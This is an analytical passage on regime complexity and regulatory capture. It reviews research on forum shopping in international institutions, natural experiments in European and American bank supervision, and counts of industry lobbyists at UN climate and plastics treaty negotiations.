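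Fragmentation has other causes too. Drezner lists the growing number of connected problems, imitation of existing institutions, and unplanned growth. He also notes that if a powerful state or interest group captures an institution, others may create a new one as a counterweight. Fragmentation would then be a response to capture, and researchers could not tell it apart from a strategy of the powerful just by counting institutions.

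Powerful states do not always want more fragmentation, because a state that already has the rules it wants has good reason to preserve them. Elsig, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that some states use trade agreements to reinforce existing rules on intellectual property, while others use them to promote alternatives.

### Lawyers, diplomats and enforcement

Drezner's main argument is that moving from no institutions to one clear set of rules makes power matter less, but adding more institutions eventually makes it matter more, whether or not anyone intends this. With one set of rules, everyone can see when a state breaks them, and even a powerful state may damage its reputation by doing so. In 2003, for example, President Bush removed tariffs on steel after a WTO ruling, even though this was politically damaging before an election.

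When several sets of rules apply, each side in a dispute can cite the one that suits it, as the United States and the European Union did over genetically modified food. The United States relied on WTO rules that required scientific proof of harm, while the EU relied on the Cartagena Protocol, an environmental treaty that allowed precaution. Drezner expects that when neither rule outranks the other, the side with more power to punish its opponent will have the advantage.

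Complexity also increases the need for expertise. A state that wants to use several institutions needs lawyers and technical specialists who understand each institution's rules and how those rules conflict. A great power already employs them. A small state may have to hire a Western law firm, which Drezner says replaces a shortage of skilled people with a budget problem. The attendance argument thus applies to expertise too, and it extends to disputes over interpreting and enforcing rules after negotiations end.

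Some of Drezner's examples support his case less well. Antigua and Barbuda won a WTO ruling against the American ban on offshore internet gambling but had little power to make the United States comply. That weakness arose within a single central institution, so merging forums would not have removed it. Drezner also cites Emilie Hafner-Burton's finding that human rights terms in American and European trade agreements had more effect than UN human rights treaties. In that case, powerful states gained influence by changing forums, but people in the partner countries may have benefited too.

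Drezner later became more cautious. In *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity* (2009), he still listed unequal expertise among the effects of complexity, but wrote that its effects on powerful actors' strategies "remain open to debate".

### The case for overlapping institutions

Drezner's 2009 article concluded *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, a symposium organised by Alter and Meunier. They asked specialists in six fields what would probably have happened without overlapping institutions, and found effects that "do not point in a single direction". European governments used new forums on migration to avoid their duties to refugees, much as Benvenisti and Downs would expect. But the European Parliament, which has no role in WTO negotiations, gained influence over human rights through bilateral trade agreements that needed its approval. Developing countries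 also won some flexibility on drug patents by taking the issue to other bodies, including the WHO.

Orsini, Morin and Young likewise dispute the claim that only powerful states can shape regime complexes. Koskenniemi and Leino go further and argue in *Fragmentation of International Law?* that new institutions have often advanced interests that traditional international law did not favour. In their view, senior judges who complained about incoherence were really worried about the decline of tradition.

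Supporters of polycentric governance, an idea associated with the political economist Elinor Ostrom, also defend fragmentation. They want many independent decision-making centres to deal with a shared problem. This lets each centre try a different approach, and it provides the protection against total failure that Cihon and colleagues noted. Alter and Meunier list both advantages, but also find that competing organisations duplicate work and undermine each other. Election monitors, for instance, compete for publicity by gathering in capital cities instead of spreading out across the country, and governments can invite the friendlier ones. But if the UN had become the main monitor, fewer governments might have admitted monitors at all.

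Benvenisti and Downs could accept most of these examples. They describe how weaker states and international officials resist fragmentation, occasionally with success, by meeting more regularly, strengthening tribunals and linking agreements. The disagreement is about how often weaker states win, which a few case studies cannot settle.

### When a new forum weakens the rules

The cases may differ because, as the political scientist Tyler Pratt argues in *Race to the Bottom?* (2018), the effect of a new institution depends on whether states regard it as a substitute for existing ones. A loan of $20 million pays for the same project whichever development bank provides it, so a government will prefer the bank with the easiest conditions. But approval from a strict election monitor is worth more than approval from a lenient one, because it is better evidence that the election was fair.

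Pratt's model places states on a scale according to how strict a policy they would choose on their own. Each institution sets a minimum standard and rewards states that meet it. A state raises its policy to the standard if the reward outweighs the disadvantages of the change.

Suppose the policies of 100 states are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100, and a state loses one unit for each point it changes its policy. An institution requires a policy of at least 60 and offers a reward worth 20 units. The 20 states between 40 and 60 raise their policies to 60. States above 60 already comply, and those below 40 would lose more by changing than they would gain from the reward.

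If another institution offers the same reward but requires only 30, the states between 40 and 60 can collect it without changing anything, so they stop adjusting. The 20 states between 10 and 30 raise their policies to 30 instead. The same number of states adjust, but the stricter institution no longer changes any state's policy. If the new standard were 10, only the ten states below it would adjust.

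The result changes if the stricter institution's reward is worth 40 and the lenient one's 20. States between 40 and 60 then meet the strict standard, and those between 10 and 30 meet the lenient one. Forty states adjust, compared with 20 if only the lenient institution existed.

The order in which the institutions appear matters too. With only the strict institution, the 40 states between 20 and 60 would have raised their policies to 60, an average increase of 20 points. With the lenient institution added, 40 states still adjust, but by only ten points on average. Differentiation therefore limits the damage from a lenient newcomer but does not remove it. Pratt's result that overlap can improve on a single institution requires the new institution to be stricter than the original and to offer a sufficiently larger reward, whereas an industry that wants weaker rules would create a more lenient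 one.

Pratt tested the theory by comparing policy changes in states that gained access to a new institution with those in similar states that did not. He matched the states by national income, income per person and whether they had gained access to other institutions in the previous three years. The comparison assumes that both groups' policies would otherwise have followed the same trend.

The election data covered 1980 to 2015, when states had between one and 11 monitoring organisations available to invite. Gaining a new one raised a state's election-quality score by about 0.25 points on an eight-point scale. For development banks, Pratt studied the poorer half of the world's states from 1996 to 2015 and used an index of how well their regulations and economic policies supported private business. A new bank had no statistically significant effect on a state's index score.

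The election result supports the theory only modestly, because the effect is small and new monitors may have appeared in regions where elections were already about to improve. Pratt also counted strict and lenient new monitors equally, so the test cannot show that strict ones caused the improvement. The banking result is even less informative, because the theory predicted either no effect or a negative one. Poor states also choose which banks to join, so membership may reflect their policies as well as influence them.

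The published version, *Value differentiation, policy change and cooperation in international regime complexes* (2023), studies schemes that certify forest projects for carbon offsets instead of studying development banks, and again finds contrasting effects. Competition between substitutes need not lower every standard. *Do multilateral lenders perform better under competition?*, by Reinsberg and Faude, found that pressure from other development banks improved the quality of newly approved World Bank projects, but not of those already under way.

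Forum shopping is also harder when one institution has authority over the others. A group of institutions arranged this way falls between a regime complex and a centralised institution. More than 20 bodies set standards for international finance, but most specialise and all work under the Financial Stability Board. Governments do little forum shopping among them. The institutions that govern biodiversity overlap more and none has authority over the rest, so their rules often conflict and governments can choose between them.

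Capture can be extensive even where there is little forum shopping. Emerging economies have been unhappy with their influence over financial standards but have not created rival bodies, so an arrangement begun by rich countries has remained in place. Pratt's measure is also an imperfect guide to capture, because it records how far states change their policies, not whether the new policies serve the public. A strict rule that an industry had written to exclude competitors could score well.

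### From powerful states to firms

Benvenisti and Downs wrote mainly about states. Their argument applies to firms only under certain conditions, because firms usually depend on a government to promote their position. Bradford, in *When the WTO Works, and How It Fails*, compared the WTO's agreement on intellectual property with its failure to agree on antitrust rules. She concluded that cooperation is likely when powerful states' interests align and concentrated interest groups within those states actively support cooperation. An industry backed by its government also benefits from that government's lawyers and ability to threaten to leave a forum.

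The public in a powerful state may not share these benefits. In a later essay, Benvenisti described the trade negotiations over the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership and the Trans-Pacific Partnership as part of a "divide and conquer" strategy. He argued that secrecy excluded affected groups in rich countries as well as poor ones.

Governments and firms can also want different things. The American steel industry lost its tariffs in 2003 because the president chose to comply with the WTO. Powerful states may even change forums to impose rules that an industry would not have chosen. The United States and the EU favoured an informal body, the Financial Action Task Force, for setting standards against money laundering, which require banks to run costly checks on their customers. In such cases, fragmentation strengthens powerful states without giving their firms what they want.

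A multinational company may prefer one rule everywhere because it is cheaper to follow, even if its home government would rather keep a choice of forums. Firms can also benefit from complexity without a powerful government behind them. Alter and Meunier suggest that governments faced with too many rules rely more on outside experts, which favours the best-organised campaigners and companies that can afford expensive lawyers. They warn that opening institutions to more outside groups could mainly help those that already have connections.

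The range of subjects a forum covers affects firms as well as weaker states. If a forum deals only with one industry's products, the industry's home government has little to gain there by giving up what the industry wants. In a broader forum, it may accept a loss on one subject to make progress on another. The United States accepted a 2001 WTO declaration on drug patents that it had not wanted, and Drezner says one reason was that it was determined to start a new round of trade talks. But a government can also use a broad forum to help an industry, by making the industry's preferred rule a condition of access to a large market.

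## Natural experiments in which regulators were split, merged or rotated

Governments that create or merge international forums usually change their members, powers and rules too, so it is hard to tell which change affected an industry's influence. National and European regulators allow cleaner comparisons, because governments have split some, moved the work of others to a higher level, and made others take turns, while the industry and its rules stayed much the same. Researchers call these reforms natural experiments because they resemble trials, although nobody designed them that way. If a reform affects only some firms, researchers can use the others to estimate what would have happened without it.

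These events also help separate a regulator's behaviour from a firm's choice of regulator. Many American banks can choose who supervises them. If the banks under one regulator look risky, the regulator may be lenient, or risky banks may have picked it. A law that assigns the regulator largely rules out the second explanation.

### Moving large European banks to a central supervisor

Until November 2014, each euro-area country supervised its own banks. The European Central Bank (ECB) then took over supervision of about 130 of the most important banks, mostly those with assets above €30 billion, under the Single Supervisory Mechanism. These banks held about 85 per cent of the area's banking assets. National supervisors kept the smaller banks, but the same rules applied to both groups.

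Those rules leave supervisors a lot of discretion. A bank must hold capital to absorb losses, and more of it against riskier loans. Large banks estimate the risk with their own models, which supervisors review and can order changes to. The models produce a risk weight, the share of a loan that counts towards the capital requirement. Suppose a bank lends €100 million at a risk weight of 47 per cent, close to the average for the German banks that later moved to the ECB. The loan counts as €47 million, so at a minimum capital ratio of 10.5 per cent the bank must hold about €4.9 million against it. A lower risk weight lets the bank lend more with the same capital.

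*Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studies 43 German banks that used their own risk models, 29 of which moved to ECB supervision. Many firms borrowed from at least one bank that moved and one that stayed. A decline in such a firm's prospects should lead all its banks to raise their estimates of its risk, so if only the banks that moved do so, the new supervisor is the likelier cause.

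For loans to the same firm, risk weights at the banks that moved rose by about 7 percentage points relative to those at the banks that stayed. In the example above, the required capital would rise from €4.9 million to about €5.7 million. Losses on the loans did not change, so the loans had probably not become riskier. The banks that moved also raised their estimates of a given borrower's chance of default by about 4 per cent relative to the other banks.

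The banks that moved were much larger, which could have affected the result. Haselmann and colleagues therefore looked at how the ECB staffed its supervision. Each bank has a team that includes national supervisors, but the team's leader cannot come from the bank's home country. If the bank has subsidiaries elsewhere in the euro area, supervisors from those countries join the team and the domestic share falls. Among German banks of similar size and complexity, those with fewer domestic supervisors reported risk weights about 2 points higher after the reform. Because the ECB was short of staff, national supervisors also filled most of the places on the teams for its smaller banks. Excluding those banks increased the main effect from 7.1 to 8.4 points.

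When national supervisors still oversaw every bank, large banks received favourable treatment. They reported risk weights 8.2 points lower than smaller banks did for loans to the same firm, even though their loss rates on these loans were 0.6 percentage points higher. The gap in risk weights disappeared under ECB supervision.

Hopes of a job in the industry, or lobbying, fit the evidence on national supervisors' leniency better than a wish to protect the local economy. Supervisors who hoped for such a job or gave way to lobbying would be more likely to favour large banks, which have more jobs to offer and more money to spend. Supervisors protecting the local economy should have favoured troubled banks, whose failure would do the most harm, but Haselmann and colleagues found no sign of this. The evidence still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for diagnosing capture, because it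 does not include anything the banks did to obtain the favour.

The ECB treated banks more equally but seems to have known less about them. Banks' models can be scored on how well they separate borrowers who later default from those who don't, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. After the reform, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 for locally supervised banks but fell from 0.63 to 0.61 for the larger banks supervised by the ECB. The ECB-supervised banks' default estimates also became less spread out, as one would expect if a supervisor demanded caution everywhere without knowing which borrowers warranted it.

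These scores suggest another explanation for the earlier favouritism. Large banks had better models, so national supervisors may have trusted them too much. That would be closer to information capture than to a bargain over jobs.

Stricter supervision also moved some risk to smaller banks. Banks under the ECB reduced their lending to a given firm by about 10 per cent relative to locally supervised banks, and cut back most on risky firms. Smaller banks took over some of this lending and many of the riskier corporate bonds. Haselmann and colleagues note that small banks are easier to close if they fail, but may be worse at managing risk. A strict central institution that covers only part of an industry may therefore push the riskiest activity towards the part it doesn't cover, even if no bank changes its supervisor.

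Evidence from more countries casts some doubt on the capture explanation. Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues (2019), in *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking*, used loan records from 15 European countries, including two outside the euro area as a check. In the countries hit hardest by the debt crisis, central supervision reduced lending to a firm whose credit quality was one standard deviation worse by about 8 per cent, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere. Lending to firms with no overdue loans rose, so the ECB did not simply make banks more cautious about all lending.

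The effect was much larger for Europe's biggest banks, but being the biggest bank in a country made no difference. If national supervisors had yielded to local influence, the leading bank of a small country should have enjoyed special leniency and then lost it. Altavilla and colleagues suggest that a central supervisor may instead pay more attention to the damage a very large bank can do across borders. They also found stronger effects where national institutions were weak, which is consistent with a more general kind of capture. Three of the four authors worked at the ECB, whose supervision they were assessing.

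### American banks with alternating examiners

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) studies a system in which two regulators take turns examining the same bank. Many American banks are chartered by a state, which supervises them alongside either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After a 1994 law, state and federal examiners began to alternate every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size. Since the schedule does not depend on a bank's condition, federal examiners are no more likely than state examiners to arrive in a bad year for the bank.

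Each examination ends with a rating from 1, the best, to 5. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and made 62 per cent of all downgrades. State examiners made 55 per cent of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal decisions. When it was the federal examiners' turn, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived, so banks may have been adjusting their books in advance.

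A bank was more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated it much more harshly than state examiners had. An increase of one standard deviation in this gap was associated with a 40 per cent higher likelihood of such trouble. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures. The gap alone doesn't show which regulator was right. Agarwal and colleagues infer from the later outcomes that lenient examiners delayed corrections, although they accept that these patterns don't prove cause and effect.

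Local economic conditions best explained the state examiners' leniency. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap in leniency between its examiners and the federal ones was about 50 per cent wider. State examiners were also more lenient where they had less training and experience. Measures of corruption in state government did not predict leniency.

The results also did not support the "revolving door" explanation, in which examiners go easy on banks that may later employ them. States where more examiners moved into finance had stricter examiners. But this test could miss some leniency by examiners who hope for a job, because Agarwal and colleagues also treat moves into finance as a sign of skill, and skilled examiners may be stricter. State examiners were about 30 per cent more lenient, relative to federal ones, towards a bank one standard deviation larger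 than average. Larger banks pay higher fees to state regulators, which suggests capture, but they also employ more local people and are harder to understand.

Leniency that protects local jobs isn't necessarily capture. A state examiner who keeps a weak bank open to prevent unemployment may be pursuing the state's idea of the public interest, even if taxpayers elsewhere bear some of the cost. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) suggested in an earlier draft of *Inconsistent Regulators* that industry capture could explain some of the differences between states, but they dropped this conclusion in the later version.

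In between, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' association, objected in a letter to the economists (CSBS, 2012). It argued that state and federal examiners share their findings and often work on the same examination, so a rating seldom reflects only one side's judgment. It said that a downgrade doesn't show that the previous rating was wrong, because a bank's condition can change quickly. It also said that a harsher rating isn't always more accurate, because state examiners may understand local conditions better. The association called the suggestion of capture insulting and said the draft contained no evidence for it. It also pointed out that regulators had never classed any of the largest banks rescued in the financial crisis as a "problem" bank.

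Some of these objections do little to weaken the main result. Cooperation should make state and federal ratings more alike, so the true difference may be larger than the measured one. Agarwal and colleagues also found the same pattern after excluding the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which state and federal staff examine jointly. A fixed rotation should spread cases of sudden deterioration at banks evenly between state and federal turns.

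The association's comparison with the rescued banks is harder to answer, because the average bank in the rotation had assets of less than $200 million in 1996. Federal examiners may be strict with a bank that matters only in one state but lenient with one that has influence in Washington.

The start of the rotation was a natural experiment too. State and federal regulators had previously overseen these banks at the same time. Once the regulators began to alternate, the banks' ratings improved relative to those of similar federally chartered banks, and the banks held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. The number of regulators had not changed, but a bank that once had to satisfy both at every examination now faced the tougher one only half the time. Two regulators gave more protection when a bank needed the approval of both than when they took turns.

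### Splitting a maritime agency in two

The banking studies compare supervisors at different levels of government. *Does the Separation of Regulatory Powers Reduce the Threat of Capture?* (Marín Uribe and Sicotte, 2003) examines a reform at a single level, in which the United States divided one maritime body's duties between two agencies, and uses it to test Laffont and Martimort's claim that separating regulators makes capture harder.

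The reform was probably the one in 1961. According to the Federal Maritime Board's *Annual Report 1961* (1961), a reorganisation in May 1950 replaced the US Maritime Commission with two bodies in the Department of Commerce. The Board regulated shipping companies' rates, services and agreements, while the Maritime Administration ran programmes to promote American shipping. The present Federal Maritime Commission dates its creation to 1961, when it took over the regulatory work as a separate agency.

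Marín Uribe and Sicotte used an event study, which measures unusual share price movements around the dates when news of a reform appeared. If shipping companies' shares normally follow the market but fall on a day when the market is flat, investors have probably learned something that lowers their forecast of the companies' profits. They found strong evidence that investors thought the split would hurt ocean carriers, and some evidence that industries with more exports than imports gained, as they might if a regulator less friendly to carriers held down freight rates.

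Share prices reflect what investors expected, not what the agencies later did. The new commission was much more active, but Gordon, in *Shipping Regulation and the Federal Maritime Commission*, attributed this largely to pressure from Congress. If investors expected that pressure, carriers' shares could have fallen even if the split itself made no difference.

The maritime reform separated the job of regulating an industry from the job of promoting it. An agency that does both has a reason to be lenient even if the industry offers it nothing, so the split may also have worked differently from the one in Laffont and Martimort's model, which divides information about a firm between regulators.

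Evidence from American insurance is closer to the model. Willenborg's *Regulatory separation as a mechanism to curb capture* (2000) studied property and liability insurers in financial distress. An insurer has a separate regulator in each state where it operates. Regulators were more likely to act against a distressed insurer if it operated in more states. Larger insurers received more lenient treatment only if they operated in a single state.

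Insurers choose where to do business, and those in many states may differ in other ways, so this was not a natural experiment. Still, the pattern fits a system in which any of several regulators can act. A failing insurer then has to persuade all of them to hold back, as in the earlier example where industry must win in all five forums.

A comparison across countries gives less support to separating supervisors. Fraccaroli tested the argument that capturing two bank supervisors is harder than capturing one, using data on 116 countries from 1970 to 2016. How a country organised supervision had no significant effect by itself on non-performing loans, which are loans that borrowers have stopped repaying on time. But bad loans are an unreliable sign of capture. American banks reported more of them when the stricter examiners were in charge, so banks under a captured supervisor might report fewer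 than they should.

### Distance from the industry and division of tasks

The banking studies, which seem to favour centralisation, compare supervisors at different distances from the banks. The maritime study seems to favour separation, but it examines a reform that divided tasks between agencies of the same government. An institution could have both protections if a distant authority gave different tasks to separate bodies.

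The ECB's supervisors were more distant in this sense than national ones because many came from other countries and because they were responsible for banks across the euro area. This resembles the preference-dilution effect in customs unions, where a lobby has less influence over a body that must consider many countries. The distance isn't mainly geographical, since the ECB has its headquarters in Frankfurt, as do several of Germany's largest banks.

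In 2014 the European reform replaced Germany's single supervisory system for banks with two, making the ECB responsible for the large banks and national authorities for the small ones. Each bank still had one main supervisor, so the reform does not show that having fewer supervisors prevents capture.

For the large banks, however, the reform was a fairly direct test of the single-target argument. Banks that had faced different supervisors in different countries now faced the same one, and could have combined their efforts to influence it. If that had made capture much easier, their risk weights should have fallen, but they rose. The ECB also didn't treat banks in the countries hardest hit by the debt crisis differently from the rest, as it might have done if their governments had pressed it for leniency. But Haselmann and colleagues' data end in 2017, only three years after the ECB took over,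 and banks may need longer than that to build relationships with a new supervisor.

Whether firms can choose their regulator also matters. Agarwal and colleagues report that states with more lenient examiners attracted more new banks. In *Regulatory Competition in the US Life Insurance Industry*, Tang (2023) used a model of the American market to estimate the effects of competition between states. States that want to attract insurers set lower capital requirements, while people in other states bear much of the cost if an insurer fails. Customers pay lower prices but face a greater risk of default, and the total losses exceed the gains. Having several regulators protects the public in Willenborg's case, where insurers faced several at once and could not simply pick the most lenient, but not in Tang's.

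### From supervisors to treaty bodies

These regulators apply rules to individual firms, but most treaty bodies write rules and leave governments to enforce them. Even in banking, the ECB and the national supervisors enforced capital rules written by an international body, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. A strict central supervisor may faithfully enforce a rule that the industry shaped. Haselmann and colleagues compare how supervisors applied the rules, so their results cannot show whether the rules themselves favoured large banks. The American state supervisors thought that the rules did favour them. In its letter, CSBS accused the largest international banks of trying to quantify their own risks to justify much lower capital under the second Basel agreement.

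Capturing a rule-maker also offers larger gains than capturing a supervisor. A bank that wins over its supervisory team mainly benefits itself, whereas a favourable clause in an international standard can benefit a whole industry wherever governments adopt it. Capture of a rule-maker is harder to detect, too. Researchers could compare thousands of loans under strict and lenient supervisors, but a global standard may have no rival to compare it with.

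Few treaty bodies have the ECB's powers to make a bank raise more capital or to take over the supervision of a small bank in trouble. The results apply more directly to the few international bodies that carry out inspections, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. On the ECB's teams, a larger share of domestic supervisors was associated with lower risk weights, so a treaty body made up of national delegates might lose much of the benefit of distance from those it regulates.

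Moving a decision to a higher level may not reduce a multinational company's influence over it. A bank that matters in one American state has little influence in Washington, but a company with offices in 50 countries may be as well known to officials at a global forum as to those at home. The banking studies also do not test the attendance argument, because supervisors and banks deal with each other largely in private, and consumer groups have little part in supervision at any level.

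## Counts of who attends international rule-making

Unlike bank supervisors, the organisers of treaty talks publish lists of participants, so campaigners and researchers can count who attended. They can use these counts to test the attendance argument's prediction that business will outnumber public-interest groups more heavily as forums multiply.

Most published counts of attendance cover a single forum, and campaigners who want industry excluded produced the best-known ones. A count from one forum, however uneven its attendance, cannot show how the balance between business and charities changes when governments split a forum into several. Suppose 20 trade associations and 20 charities attend one forum, which governments then split into five. If each association can afford to attend four of the new forums and each charity only two, business fills 80 places and charities fill 40, so business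 has gone from parity to a two-to-one majority.

### The same rules for trade associations and charities

Durkee calls the access rules of international organisations "interest blind", meaning they treat an association of companies the same way as a charity. At the UN climate talks, trade groups have the same status and access permits as environmental charities, according to the AFP report *Thousands of big energy reps at UN climate talks* (2019).

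Applying the same admission rules to everyone may not produce equal attendance, because the side with more money can set up more associations and send more people through each. Rules that exclude companies may also have little effect. Businesses cannot register for the plastics treaty talks in their own names, for example, so their staff often attend with a trade association or a government.

Berman cites an OECD survey of 50 international organisations, most of which choose the outside groups that may take part in their rule-making. This selection could correct an imbalance among participants or deepen it, depending on who chooses.

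A badge seldom shows whose interests its holder serves, so counting an industry's representatives means classifying participants one by one. The total can vary enormously with the definition of a representative. At COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026, the campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out counted five delegates for the French oil company TotalEnergies. Marchand (2026), in *Une centaine de personnes liées à TotalEnergies accréditées à la COP31*, counted at least 112 people with links to the company, most of whom came through lobby groups that it belongs to.

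### Codex and genetically modified food

Berman finds that industry groups vastly outnumber public-interest groups among observers at the Codex Alimentarius Commission. This evidence clearly shows which side attends more, but it is imprecise because it leaves out any company staff in national delegations, who could influence a government's position directly. Codex is a single forum for food standards across the world, so the imbalance among its observers does not depend on having many forums to attend.

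The dispute over labelling genetically modified food is one test of whether having far more observers at Codex gave industry more influence. Codex members debated the issue for about 20 years, and Berman attributes most of the opposition to labelling to the power of the biotechnology and food industries. Companies that wanted no agreement on labels benefited while the debate continued, but the consumer view eventually prevailed.

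Attendance numbers alone do not explain the delay or the result. Since observers cannot vote, industry needed governments to hold out on its behalf, and some governments had their own reasons to do so. The United States, which was in dispute with the European Union over these foods, had farm exports to protect as well as biotechnology companies. Berman says only that the case "plausibly reflects" industry's power over the public interest. Meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for diagnosing capture would require showing that companies' efforts changed what governments did.

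### The UN climate conferences

Much more detailed counts exist for the UN climate conferences, or COPs. Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO), a coalition representing more than 450 organisations, goes through the UN's provisional list of participants line by line. *KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025) sets out the method the coalition used up to COP30. It defines a fossil fuel lobbyist as any delegate who can reasonably be assumed to be seeking to influence policy in the interests of the fossil fuel industry or a company in it.

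The coalition assumes that everyone at a COP is trying to influence policy, so in practice it looks only at whom a delegate represents. It counts staff of companies with significant business in fossil fuels, including selling electricity made from them. It also counts everyone in a trade association's delegation if the association has significant fossil fuel involvement in its governance or a recent record of lobbying for the industry.

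The number of fossil fuel lobbyists at UN climate conferences rose from 503 at COP26 in 2021 to 1,602 at COP30 in Brazil in 2025, according to Tveitdal (2026) in *Stadig flere fossillobbyister finner veien til COP*. The number was higher in 2023 and 2024. Xie, Escher and colleagues, in *Tracing inclusivity at UNFCCC conferences through side events and interest group dynamics*, analysed 2,347 delegates whom a coalition had identified as fossil fuel lobbyists at COP28 in 2023. Global Witness' *Fossil fuel lobbyists eclipse delegations from most climate-vulnerable nations at COP29* gives 1,773 for 2024.

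The number of lobbyists fell after COP28, but their share of participants rose from about 3 per cent to nearly 4 per cent at COP30 because total attendance fell faster. Some of the earlier growth in their number may reflect better records, since lobbyists are easier to identify now that participants have to declare their employer and their relationship to it.

The definition is broad in some respects. Companies with more than ten delegates on the COP28 list include ExxonMobil and BP, but also Britain's National Grid and Iberdrola, a Spanish utility with a large renewable energy business. These companies are unlikely to want the same climate policies.

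Counting whole delegations is also contentious. The International Emissions Trading Association had 116 people at COP28, the most of any trade association counted in Global Witness' *Record number of fossil fuel lobbyists granted access to COP28 climate talks*. Xie and colleagues found that staff of major oil and gas companies made up less than 10 per cent of the association's delegation. The coalition replies that anyone who accepts a badge from such a group has chosen to associate with it publicly.

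Other features of the method make the total too low. The coalition can use only what delegates disclose, and it leaves out banks, law firms and consultancies unless the overwhelming majority of their work is for the fossil fuel industry. In Kick Big Polluters Out's *Fossil fuel lobbyists flood COP30 climate talks in Brazil* (2025), Brice Böhmer of Transparency International says that more than half of all delegation members withheld or obscured their affiliations.

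The same release compares the roughly 1,600 lobbyists with the 1,061 delegates from the ten countries most vulnerable to climate change. This comparison between an entire global industry and a few governments shows how little capacity poor countries have. But the attendance argument also concerns the ratio of business to public-interest groups, and measuring that would require an equally careful count of environmental, consumer and similar organisations.

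The coalition Kick Big Polluters Out changed its approach for COP31. Its *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) covers only companies and associations with a record of obstructing climate policy, according to scores from the think tank InfluenceMap. It found 103 such groups, 60 of them from the fossil fuel industry and the rest mainly from finance, farming, technology and general business associations. Choosing groups by their lobbying record avoids treating every energy company as an opponent of climate policy. It also makes the result incomparable with the count of 1,602 lobbyists at COP30, so the two figures don't show a trend.

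#### Entry through governments

Many industry delegates do not attend as observers. At COP31 the 103 groups had 203 delegates with non-governmental organisations, 222 on "party overflow" badges, 45 as guests of Türkiye and 31 in countries' official negotiating teams. Anderson (2026) explains in *Polluting Industries Swarm COP31, Outnumber Climate-Vulnerable Nations* that governments give overflow badges to guests outside their official teams. If these categories do not overlap, about 60 per cent of the delegates came through governments, and a count of observers would have missed them.

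Xie and colleagues found that state-owned fossil fuel companies mostly entered COP28 through governments, especially in developing countries, while international oil companies relied more on business associations in rich countries. The host, the United Arab Emirates, nominated the most fossil fuel delegates, 7.6 per cent of the total.

Rich countries also give conference badges to people with fossil fuel links. Transparency International's *COP Talks* identified 63 who attended COP30 through nine EU governments. Sabido (2026) reports in *EU brings fewer fossil fuel lobbyists to COP31 following public pressure* that Italy brought 50 industry representatives to COP31, up from 12 a year earlier, while France cut its number from 22 to 17. The European Commission brought none for the third year running. These differences arose under the same UN rules, so a government's own choices strongly affect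 how many lobbyists it brings.

An industry can also benefit from governments' positions without sending anyone. Xie and colleagues mention a leaked letter in which OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, urged its members to reject any text targeting fossil fuels rather than emissions. A government that followed this advice would have defended the industry's interests even if its delegation included no company staff.

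#### What lobbyists do at the conferences

Some of the people in these counts may have little to do with the negotiations. The Norwegian climate researcher Bård Lahn, a regular participant, told Tveitdal that the rising numbers need not cause concern. In his view, companies increasingly use COPs to present themselves as green and promote their preferred solutions, such as carbon capture. Such promotion could still influence policy in the long run, but it differs from changing a treaty text.

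Different groups are prominent at side events, the talks and panels that organisations hold alongside the negotiations. Xie and colleagues examined 4,688 side events from 2003 to 2023 and found that environmental and research groups from rich countries hosted more of the energy events than other groups did. Groups that campaign to phase out fossil fuels often worked together and were central to the network of hosts. The organisations that had nominated fossil fuel delegates were on the edge of that discussion and concentrated on topics such as renewable energy.

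Developing countries were also underrepresented by this measure. They and their organisations hosted only 25 per cent of the energy events at COP28, although these countries have 83 per cent of the world's population. Xie and colleagues suggest that groups in rich countries have more capacity to organise events. The attendance argument may therefore apply better to the gap between rich and poor countries than to the gap between business and its critics, since well-funded environmental groups can afford to take part too.

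### The plastics treaty talks

In 2022 governments began negotiating a treaty to end plastic pollution, with a two-year timetable. The Center for International Environmental Law (CIEL), a campaign group, has counted lobbyists at successive sessions. The number rose from 143 at the third session to 196 at the fourth, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Foxes in the Henhouse*. CIEL found 221 at the fifth session in Busan, South Korea, in 2024, and 234 when that session resumed in Geneva in August 2025.

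CIEL's method resembles the one Kick Big Polluters Out used for the climate talks. Break Free From Plastic's *Fossil Fuel and Petrochemical Lobbyists Overrun Plastics Treaty Negotiations INC-5.2* (2025) reproduces CIEL's definition of a lobbyist, which covers anyone who represents the interests of a fossil fuel or chemical company or its shareholders. This includes staff of think tanks and non-profit groups that receive significant support from those industries or have a record of lobbying for their positions. CIEL left out consumer goods and waste companies, which also have a large stake in the treaty, and relied on what participants disclosed.

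The 234 lobbyists in Geneva outnumbered the 60 people from a coalition of independent scientists by almost four to one, and the 36 from the Indigenous Peoples' Caucus by more than six to one. Like the climate figures, these comparisons leave out much of the public-interest side, including many of the environmental groups that helped CIEL with its analysis.

Nineteen of the lobbyists, or 8 per cent, were in national delegations, six of them in Egypt's. The rest attended in other delegations, and at Busan the overwhelming majority had come with trade associations. The treaty secretariat told Climate Home News (*Fossil fuel lobby secures "record" access to crunch talks*) that each government or accredited organisation chooses its own delegation, and that private-sector observers had given their names and affiliations to aid transparency.

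The main dispute in the negotiations was whether the treaty should limit plastic production. Most countries wanted limits, but Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and other oil and gas producers opposed them, as did ExxonMobil and BASF. Because negotiators preferred to decide by consensus, a few governments could block an agreement. These governments earn money from oil and gas and might have opposed limits even if no company had attended. The fact that the industry sent many people and got the result it wanted is therefore weak evidence that their attendance produced that result.

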